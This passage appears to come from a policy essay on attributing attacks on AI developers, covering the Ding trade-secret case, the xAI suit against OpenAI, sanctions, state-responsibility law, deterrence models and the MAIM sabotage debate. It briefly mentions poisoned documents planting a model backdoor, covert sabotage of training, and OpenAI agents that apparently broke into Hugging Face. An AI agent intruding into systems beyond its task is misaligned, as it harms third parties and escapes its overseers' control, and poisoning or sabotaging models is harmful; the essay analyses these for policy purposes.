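The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

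The problem was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria found it very hard to infer an intention in April from conduct five months later. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have formed the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed out that Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer in December 2023, but Chhabria told them they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

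The acquittal partly reflects how prosecutors built their case, so it does not rule out that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government. Ding's own lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, take the case as a sign that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a state. In general, though, ineptitude is weak evidence against a link to a state, because UglyGorilla was also careless and, according to US prosecutors, worked for the Chinese army.

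On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

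A commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out. Even the commercial link was incomplete. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The theft convictions do not contradict this, since a person can be guilty of stealing a secret for someone's benefit before anyone has benefited.

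### xAI, its former engineer and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about Grok, its chatbot, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there, an order that protects the plaintiff while a case continues and does not decide whether the defendant is liable. In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets.

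Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*), so xAI can't bring the same claims again, but it can appeal. Lin did not decide whether Li took the files, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit against Li.

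The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI before it reached the stage of proof, although some reports say that xAI failed to "prove" it. In deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the accusation plausible. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

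This test is hard for victims to meet because the best evidence of what a new employer asked for is in that employer's messages and code, and a plaintiff usually needs a plausible complaint before a court will grant broad access to them. But without the test, any developer could search a rival's records whenever an engineer left to join that rival.

Under US trade-secret law, a company is liable if it acquires, uses or discloses a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, someone obtained improperly. A departing engineer's theft doesn't prove that the new employer did any of this. The engineer may want the files for private reference, to impress new colleagues or, as in Ding's case, for a start-up. The new employer may never receive them, or may receive an idea from them without learning its source, since an engineer who suggests a better data mixture in a meeting rarely says where it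 came from.

To connect the new employer to the theft, an investigator needs evidence of something the employer did. For example, a recruiter may have asked for a particular document, or the stolen files may turn up on the employer's servers. Hiring from a competitor is poor evidence because AI developers routinely do it.

Prosecutors do sometimes prove the connection. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other crimes, though it acquitted the company of racketeering (Robinson, 2026, *Brooklyn jury convicts Huawei of trade-secret conspiracy and Iran sanctions crimes*). Prosecutors had alleged that Huawei ran a bonus programme for employees who obtained confidential information from competitors. Such a programme, if it existed, would be the kind of evidence xAI lacked, because a company that pays for stolen secrets can't easily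 blame a rogue employee. Jurors don't give reasons, so it is unclear how much the allegation influenced the verdict.

A case over DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, ended differently. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a consultant, of stealing the method to sell to a Chinese steel group. The group's own trial began only in 2026, and the Justice Department dropped the case after a few days, before the jury had decided whether the group was guilty, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

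### Standards of proof

The word "accused" can describe a company that has lost a trial and one that appears in a competitor's blog post. The main ways of accusing someone in the United States differ in how much proof they require and in whether the accused can challenge it:

| Accusation | Who decides | What they must find | Can the accused test the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Jury or judge | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, at trial |
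| Civil liability | Jury or judge | Usually, that the claim is more likely true than not | Yes, and each side can demand the other's records |
| Indictment | Grand jury | Probable cause | Only if the case reaches court |
| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | President | A "determination", with no stated level of proof | Only afterwards, and in part |
| Intelligence assessment | Analysts | Low, moderate or high confidence | No |
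| Company blog post | The company | Whatever the company chooses | Not unless it sues |

In the Ding case, a grand jury approved the espionage charges and a trial jury unanimously convicted, but the judge then found that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. This gap in the prosecution's case came to light because a defence lawyer had seen the evidence and could argue about dates. No defence lawyer has similarly tested the evidence against the Chinese officers charged over APT1's break-ins.

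An accused company could in theory sue a blog's publisher for defamation. But it would then have to hand over its own records, which even an innocent company might want to keep from a competitor.

Sanctions can go further than Chhabria's ruling did. On 19 October 2026, two months after the ruling, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities over Ding's theft. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's government strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

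The sanctions do not formally contradict the ruling, because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act doesn't require a link to a foreign state. The act requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. Providing significant financial support for such a theft is also enough. Under the act, "knowingly" includes cases where someone should have known, and the president can put part of the reasoning in a classified annex.

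The standard matters most for MiraclePlus. The State Department's published reasons are that Ding advertised an ability to replicate Google's technology in China and that MiraclePlus then funded Ding's company. An investor who hears such a pitch has good reason to ask where the technology came from, but the published reasons do not show that MiraclePlus asked for Google's documents or ever saw them. The act also covers only thefts since 5 January 2023, so it could apply only to about the last four months of Ding's uploading and to the December download, which prosecutors never presented to the jury as a theft.

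The act's first use, in February 2026, rested on a closer connection than MiraclePlus's investment in a start-up. In the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026), the United States accused Operation Zero, a Russian company that openly deals in tools for breaking into computers, of buying tools that Peter Williams had stolen from an American defence contractor.

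Companies can challenge some listings in court. In August 2026 an appeals court partly sided with a drone maker that the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company, because the department had given no public rationale (Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*). The department made that listing under a different law. A company may also lose customers and investors before a court asks for reasons.

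### When a company's act counts as a state's

International law has its own test for connecting an operator to a government. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set it out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments widely treat these articles as a statement of existing law.

A state is responsible for whatever its own organs do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. If Unit 61398 carried out APT1's break-ins, China was responsible for them, even if no one can show that it ordered them. For private people and companies, Article 8 of the Commission's text requires that they were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, at the time. A state can also become responsible later by acknowledging the conduct and adopting it as its own.

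The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it holds a state responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. In 1986 the court ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, and had helped to choose their targets. The court held the United States responsible for arming and training the contras, but not for their abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. An international criminal tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the court declined to adopt it in 2007.

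Knowledge alone would not meet either test. According to Defense One, US agencies said in a September 2026 advisory that the Chinese government was likely aware of the six companies' distillation. Even if the agencies proved this, they would show only that officials knew what the companies were doing, not that officials had told them to do it or had run the campaigns.

The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility does not attribute a company's conduct to a state just because the state owns the company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the government could probably have ordered a distillation campaign, but an investigator would still need evidence that it did.

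A state that knows about a harmful operation can also be at fault for failing to act, even when the operator is unknown. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. This duty to act would be difficult to apply to distillation, because governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. It also concerns acts that violate another state's rights, while the distillers' clearest offence was to break private companies' terms of use.

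A UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a 2015 report that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The norm is not binding, and the group did not say how much evidence an accuser should show or to whom. The British government holds that international law doesn't oblige a state to publish its evidence. China often demands evidence when others accuse it.

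The September advisory largely falls outside this norm because it accuses companies. Only the remark about awareness concerns the Chinese state, and the agencies published no evidence for it. The wording may honestly report what they knew, but it also lets them suggest that Beijing was involved without making an accusation they would have to defend.

### The choice to accuse in public

A government that is confident about the culprit can still keep quiet. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets argue that a government has to weigh what it knows about the operation and the attacker against the wider political situation, the positions of its allies and the law. They add that more public attribution is not always better and that governments often understand its risks poorly. They recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", in which a government makes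 public accusations for a consistent purpose and assesses the possible harm case by case.

Naming a culprit can warn other victims and prepare the public for sanctions. It can also persuade allies to join in, or put on record that a government considers the conduct unacceptable. But a detailed accusation may expose an agency's sources. It also creates pressure to respond, which is awkward for a government that has no good response or is in the middle of trade talks. Governments that spy on others may hesitate to condemn methods they use themselves.

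Outsiders should therefore not read much into silence or delay. France's ten-year wait to blame Russia for the attack on TV5Monde, for example, may have had more to do with relations between the two countries than with the evidence. A sudden accusation may likewise reflect a new policy more than new evidence.

Egloff and Smeets wrote about governments, but companies have to make a similar choice. OpenAI told nobody outside the company about its 2023 break-in, which spared it embarrassment and questions from customers. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, had less business to lose by naming three Chinese developers than a company with Chinese customers would. Naming them also helped Anthropic present the problem as an attack on the American industry rather than a weakness in its own account checks. Other developers may have detected the same customers and kept quiet.

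### Accusers with something to gain

Nearly everyone who accuses a rival AI developer benefits if people believe the accusation. xAI competes with OpenAI for customers and engineers, and Anthropic wants limits on chip exports to China. Defense One noted that when the September advisory came out, advocacy groups were pressing the White House to tighten controls on chips for China. Officials can also have a stake in who is blamed. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

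Secrecy makes these interests harder to discount. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency is withholding evidence to protect a source or because the evidence is weak. Even an honest agency is unlikely to discover its own mistakes if nobody outside can look for them.

But the accusers usually also hold the best evidence. Only Google had the record of Ding's uploads, and only Anthropic can see which accounts queried Claude. Outsiders without a stake seldom have access to the logs, so if investigators dismissed every witness with a stake, they would have almost nobody left to ask.

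A calculation with made-up numbers suggests how to treat such witnesses. Suppose an accused company is as likely to be guilty as innocent. A neutral accuser would accuse 90 per cent of guilty companies and 5 per cent of innocent ones, so its accusation alone raises the probability of guilt to about 95 per cent (0.90 / 0.95). An accuser that gains from the blame might accuse 30 per cent of innocent companies, so its accusation raises the probability only to 75 per cent (0.90 / 1.20). Now suppose both accusers publish records that would exist in 90 per cent of cases if the company were guilty and 2 per cent if it were innocent. The probabilities rise to 99.9 and 99.3 per cent, so the accuser's motive hardly matters.

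This works only if the records are genuine and complete. An accuser with a stake in the outcome can mislead without forging anything, for example by leaving out innocent customers who used the same reseller, so someone on the other side has to be able to ask what is missing.

Ding's lawyers could do that. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its account of the copying survived an 11-day trial and a motion for acquittal. The claim about the Chinese state, which rested much more on what prosecutors inferred from slides and an application form, did not. The six companies in the September advisory have had no comparable opportunity, though they have not publicly sought one. An independent attribution body could examine such evidence without publishing it, but would still depend on the accusers to hand over all of it.

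## Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Anyone who threatens to punish an attack has to decide how sure of the culprit to be before acting. Suppose that punishing the guilty party brings a benefit B, for example by discouraging the next attack, and that punishing an innocent party costs C. If the suspect is guilty with probability p, punishment pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

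If C is three times B, the threshold is 0.75. In the earlier three-suspect example, the first suspect's probability of guilt given the malware is 0.86, which is above the threshold. If the other two suspects could have imitated the malware, the probability falls to 0.60 and punishment is no longer worthwhile. An impostor can therefore prevent punishment by creating enough doubt, without convincing the victim that someone else is guilty.

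Punishing an innocent party can do great harm. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks while preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

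### Several suspects at once

The threshold formula takes the probability of guilt as given. But that probability depends partly on how often each suspect attacks, which depends on how the suspects expect the victim to respond. Baliga and colleagues' mathematical model solves for the suspects' attacks and the victim's response together.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it knows about the incident, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing seems wrong.

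The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had staged it. The defender can also miss an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet, or blame the wrong party, as American investigators did with Iraq.

After seeing the signal, the defender uses Bayes' rule to estimate each suspect's probability of guilt, and it punishes any suspect above the threshold. An attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings. If being punished costs the attacker 1, it attacks when its gain is greater than

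the sum over all signals of (chance of the signal if it attacks − chance of the signal if nobody attacks) × chance of punishment after that signal

Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises a company's chance of punishment, because a company that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to hold back. Suppose a company would face a 60 per cent chance of punishment if it attacked and a 10 per cent chance if nobody did. Attacking adds 50 percentage points to its risk. If the defender starts acting on weaker evidence and these chances rise to 80 and 40 per cent, attacking adds only 40 points, so the defender deters less even though it punishes more often.

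Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. They also find that when one state attacks more often, the others do too. That state becomes a more likely culprit whenever the defender detects an attack, so the other suspects face less punishment.

Baliga and colleagues criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 strategy of concentrating on China and Russia because other states will attack more if they expect to escape attention. Those extra attacks also make any given attack less likely to be Chinese or Russian. Similarly, if American AI developers assume that China is behind every theft, another government or a domestic competitor can steal with less risk.

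In an extension of the model that covers false flags, an impostor prefers, all else being equal, to imitate a group that attacks often and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against that group. North Korea's Lazarus, which the makers of Olympic Destroyer imitated, fits this description well.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

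Many improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify the attackers. But detecting more attacks without being able to identify the attackers can weaken deterrence.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as potential attackers, who are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack. Iran punishes a suspect only if the probability of its guilt is above 0.75. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all leave evidence that looks Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects leave evidence that looks Israeli half the time and Saudi the other half.

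In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50 per cent. When the evidence looks Israeli, the probability that Israel is guilty is

0.8 × 2/3 / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.76

This is just enough for Iran to punish Israel. Evidence that looks Saudi is conclusive, so Iran punishes Saudi Arabia as well.

Better detection can lead both countries to attack whenever they can. Suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. The probability of Saudi guilt, given evidence that looks Saudi, drops from 1 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so the probability of Israeli guilt drops to about 0.62. Iran then stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

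More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, though not in every attack. Finding the code in an attack identifies the culprit, but when it is missing, the analysts may now doubt an attribution they would previously have accepted. In the numerical example, the attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities before the discovery and a third afterward. A developer that starts watermarking its model's outputs could have the same problem if people come to treat a missing watermark as proof of innocence.

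These results don't mean that a developer should avoid detecting intrusions. In the model, detection only helps the defender decide whom to punish, and an attack does the same damage whether or not the defender notices it. A real developer that detects an attack can shut the intruder out or restore a clean copy of its AI model, which may be worth far more than deterrence.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to how it will respond. Once an attack is over, the defender is often tempted to let it go, and attackers know this. If the defender can bind itself to respond, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more, than before. The best commitment may still involve retaliating less after weak evidence. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either weak or strong evidence. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after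 strong evidence and never after weak evidence, because as attacks become rarer, a larger share of weak signals are false alarms.

In the model, adding a more damaging punishment to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may use the milder punishment in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used the severe one.

### The blame game and the largest attacks

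Publicly blaming the culprit isn't always wise. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models how the victim of an attack should respond. The best response depends on how much the victim knows, how vulnerable the attacker is and how bad each outcome would be. Robert Axelrod, one of the researchers, told R&D World that a victim should not always blame and retaliate, because the attacker may not be vulnerable. Tolerating an attack can therefore be rational, even when the public demands a response.

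The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* notes that investigators can often trace an attack to an area but have much more trouble showing that the hackers worked for a state. A government may therefore be confident enough to punish the hackers but not nearly confident enough to punish the state.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay was more optimistic in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), arguing that the largest attacks are the easiest to attribute. A complicated operation against a valuable target gives the attacker more chances to make mistakes, and the victim will spend far more on finding the culprit. Threats may therefore deter serious attacks even while minor intrusions continue every day.

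This argument works well for operations that need many people and months of access, but less well for AI, where a small operation can do great damage. One employee can copy a company's most valuable documents, and a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model. It also depends on the victim knowing that it has suffered a large attack, and Iran did not know about Stuxnet for years.

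### How well the models fit AI developers

AI developers do face several plausible attackers and uncertain evidence, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues. Other assumptions fit less well.

In the model, a defender never gains from punishing an innocent party. A company might, because weakening a competitor can help its business even if the competitor is innocent. If that gain outweighs the drawbacks of punishing, the threshold disappears and the company will want to punish its competitor on almost any evidence. This also undermines deterrence, since a competitor that expects to be blamed whether or not it is guilty gains little by refraining from sabotage and theft.

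Companies usually depend on governments for serious punishment, because a developer can close accounts or sue but can't impose sanctions. The developer gets much of the benefit of punishment, while the government and other companies may be harmed by a mistake or a trade dispute. The developer will therefore tend to favour punishment on weaker evidence than the government would accept.

The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A rival can't see a developer's logs, so it may not notice that detection has improved. Baliga and colleagues say their results would still hold if attackers had only a rough idea, and they consider complete ignorance unrealistic. But a developer that keeps a new detection method secret can avoid some of the perverse effects.

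For training sabotage, false alarms are the main difficulty. In the earlier calculation, the probability of sabotage given a suspicious login before a crash was only about 4 per cent, which is below any reasonable threshold for punishment.

Some attacks also involve no decision that a threat could influence. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. The threat of punishment might make a developer more careful with its tests, but that is more like discouraging negligence through the law than deterring an enemy.

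Even perfect attribution won't deter an attacker who stands to gain more from the attack than they would lose from the punishment. A company trying to catch up with the leading developers may decide that the attack is worth a few fines or closed accounts.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence usually means threatening to respond after an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a threat that states would carry out earlier, before a rival finishes building a dangerous AI system. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

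The argument for deterrence starts with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone might be able to dominate every other state, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail. They would also be able to sabotage it, because AI projects depend on large, visible data centres and are hard to protect. A state that expected sabotage would hesitate to bid for dominance.

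The threatened responses form a ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as making a model turn out worse than it should. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default. They want states to make it more stable by explaining the ladder to one another, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspections.

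The threat of sabotage deters rivals only if they know that it works, but covert sabotage is meant to be deniable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge". They also point out that training runs are unpredictable, which provides cover for many cyberattacks. A government whose new model disappoints because of sabotage may blame its engineers, buy more chips and try again, in which case the sabotage has only delayed the work.

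A state can sometimes acquire a reputation for sabotage without admitting to it. Most governments probably believe that the United States and Israel can carry out an operation like Stuxnet. But that reputation took years to form, and it formed because the malware escaped. A state can't count on a similar accident whenever it wants to send a warning.

The victim may also blame the wrong state. If Russia sabotaged an American project and left few traces, Washington might well suspect China. Officials who were already expecting an attack could also blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that AI may make the culprits harder to trace in attacks on power grids and water systems, and so raise the risk of escalation between great powers. Explaining the ladder in advance would help a victim understand why it had been attacked, but would not help it identify the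 attacker.

An openly acknowledged attack would solve both problems, but the victim would also know whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather let the United States win the AI race than take that risk. Secrecy therefore makes an attack safer for the attacker but less effective as a deterrent.

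### The critics and the reply

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns a different uncertainty, whether a state can tell how far a rival's AI project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because much of its progress came from better methods. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and across many laboratories, which would make it hard to follow. A state might sabotage a harmless cloud-computing project, or miss a dangerous one until it was too late. The spying needed to follow a rival's progress could itself cause a confrontation, since the same spies could steal the technology.

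Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, an action that would trigger sabotage. In the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis replies that this comes very late and may happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Inspections would help, but under MAIM a state obtains them by threatening sabotage, and it can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't yet see. Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power.

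Another objection is that sabotage may not work well enough. Abecassis notes that developers save copies of their models and can go back to an earlier one. Abecassis also describes exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. Both sides often sabotage each other, but this only slows them down. Suppose a government gives its project a 50 per cent chance of success and values success at ten times the cost. Rivals would have to cut that chance below 10 per cent before the project stopped being worthwhile. If the prize is global dominance, the government may value success at far more than ten times the cost.

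Researchers at RAND add that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it. The threat of destruction therefore gives the state little reason to stop voluntarily.

The obvious remedy for these two objections would make attribution important, even though neither objection directly concerns it. If sabotage can't stop a project, a state may have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis warns that this would be more dangerous than just stopping a project. It would also lead to retaliation, and the retaliating state would need to know whom to attack.

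Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, the third of which is that a victim knows who launched the missiles. By contrast, advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, and a swarm of autonomous agents might have no clear operator to punish. They also object that red lines are unclear, that states have a poor view of rivals' projects, and that states might not carry out their threats.

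Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". States sabotage a project because they see it as a threat, not in retaliation for an attack. A government that expects someone to sabotage its project therefore has a reason not to start, even if it will never learn who did it. They also say that states would have time to notice and respond, since most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

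"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that sabotage can discourage a project even if no one identifies the saboteur, just as frequent burglaries can discourage people from opening a shop. But the paper also suggests that early, limited attacks under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could warn a state that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the state has to recognise the attack as a warning and know whose line it has crossed, or it won't know which government to negotiate with. It also has to believe that the attacks will stop if it complies, and an anonymous saboteur can't promise that.

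Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threats would be useful even if they didn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less risky research methods if rivals made clear which ones they feared most. This benefit is plausible but more modest, and it depends on rivals making their threats openly, though they could keep individual acts of sabotage secret.

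### Threats against the distillers

The US response to distillation in 2026 gives a rough idea of how threats work when the accuser is fairly confident of the culprits. It included the White House memorandum in April and, Uren reported, a formal State Department protest to Beijing. Uren expected the measures to have some effect but not to stop the copying, because similar measures had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft and the technology was too valuable for Chinese developers to give up.

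The threats became more specific in September, when US agencies accused six companies by name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy certain American goods and technology. Bessent reserved these penalties for distillation that crossed "the line into IP theft", but did not say where that line was.

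Two American measures followed that autumn, but neither is evidence that the United States carried out Bessent's threat. The October sanctions punished the theft of Google's documents, which is a different offence. The November restrictions on data centres abroad make it harder for Chinese companies to train models, whether or not those companies have distilled another developer's models.

There is little sign that the accusations and early warnings changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out at about 640,000 exchanges a day between 22 April and 5 June, and about 1.6 million a day between May and July. The periods overlap, and Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic. Even so, the figures show no fall that would suggest deterrence. They also end before Bessent threatened sanctions, so they can't show whether the threat had any effect.

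The clearest reported change came from better defences. If Reuters' anonymous source on Moonshot is right, safeguards made distillation harder but may also have pushed some of it towards other American developers.

The weak response doesn't necessarily mean that officials doubted who was responsible, because punishing the right party can also do harm. Suppose that any punishment, deserved or not, does harm D by disrupting trade talks or provoking countermeasures. The threshold then rises to (C + D) / (B + C). With B at 1, C at 3 and D at 0.5, it is 0.875, so a probability of 0.86 no longer justifies punishment. If D is as large as B, punishment has no net benefit even when guilt is certain.

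Diplomacy may have discouraged a stronger US response in 2026. Uren suggested that the April memorandum might have left out chip export controls because President Trump was about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. When the September advisory came out, Trump was preparing to host Xi in Washington later that month. Better evidence about who had sent the requests would have done little to remove this obstacle.

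The model by Baliga and colleagues also suggests that milder responses may have made matters worse, because a government that can issue an advisory or a diplomatic protest may do so instead of imposing sanctions. But if the government would never have imposed sanctions, the milder response does not weaken deterrence and may help other companies protect themselves.

### Denial and a declared policy

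Deterrence by denial avoids much of this difficulty because it works by making an attack likely to fail. The defender doesn't need to identify possible attackers or persuade anyone that its evidence is sound. According to Abecassis's essay, strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to lead to escalation, provided the defence is credible.

Denial and punishment can also deter together a theft that neither would deter alone. Suppose that a successful theft is worth 10 to the thief, an attempt costs 1 and half of all attempts succeed. The expected profit is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. A penalty of 6, imposed after half of all attempts, reduces the profit to 1, so the theft is still worth trying. Better security that lowers the chance of success to 30 per cent reduces the profit to 2 without any penalty. With both measures, the thief expects to lose 1.

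Uren considers restrictions on chip exports the most effective tool against Chinese developers, and they work by denial too. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips. It eventually used Nvidia chips, partly because Chinese companies still had access to older ones and partly because the restrictions were leaky. The restrictions therefore delayed DeepSeek but didn't stop it. They also affect Chinese developers that have never distilled an American model, so they give a company no particular reason to avoid distillation.

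Protecting AI projects too well would undermine MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres against sabotage, because a project that nobody can stop would look like a bid for dominance. They also want developers to keep their weights out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors. Some defences against theft also hinder sabotage. Careful vetting of staff, for example, would hinder both a terrorist group trying to steal weights and a foreign government trying to plant a saboteur.

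Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit this is risky. It would also depend far more on attribution than MAIM does, since the United States would be committed to retaliate massively after an attack designed to look like an accident or someone else's work.

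Gekker and colleagues propose a less drastic approach in their July 2026 agenda for AI security. The US government would decide in advance how to respond if another state stole model weights or sabotaged an AI developer. A mostly classified internal policy would guide officials, and a shorter public declaration would warn other states to expect sanctions or diplomatic consequences. At the time, no government office was responsible for preparing such a policy.

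They are fairly optimistic about attribution. They say the government generally succeeds in identifying who was behind major cyber operations but has more trouble proving it in public. The policy would therefore have to specify how the United States would act when the accused state denied responsibility. This is a sensible priority, since several governments have denied well-supported accusations, and a rule that required the accused to agree would be useless. But outsiders can't easily check the claim that the government generally succeeds.

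The results on commitment support declaring a policy in advance. A government that promises to respond to well-supported cases should deter more attacks than one that decides each time under diplomatic pressure, but it shouldn't promise to respond to every suspicious incident. Gekker and colleagues also want the declaration vague enough to leave officials some choice. That probably does little harm if only the exact penalty is vague, but attackers would have the same doubts as before if they couldn't tell whether the government would act at all.

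Gekker and colleagues also warn that a public list of protected assets could show other states what is worth stealing. If a policy relies on classified evidence, a foreign company may be unable to tell what evidence would lead to sanctions or what would clear it. It may then expect punishment even if it behaves well, which gives it less reason to do so.

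## Verification between rival developers

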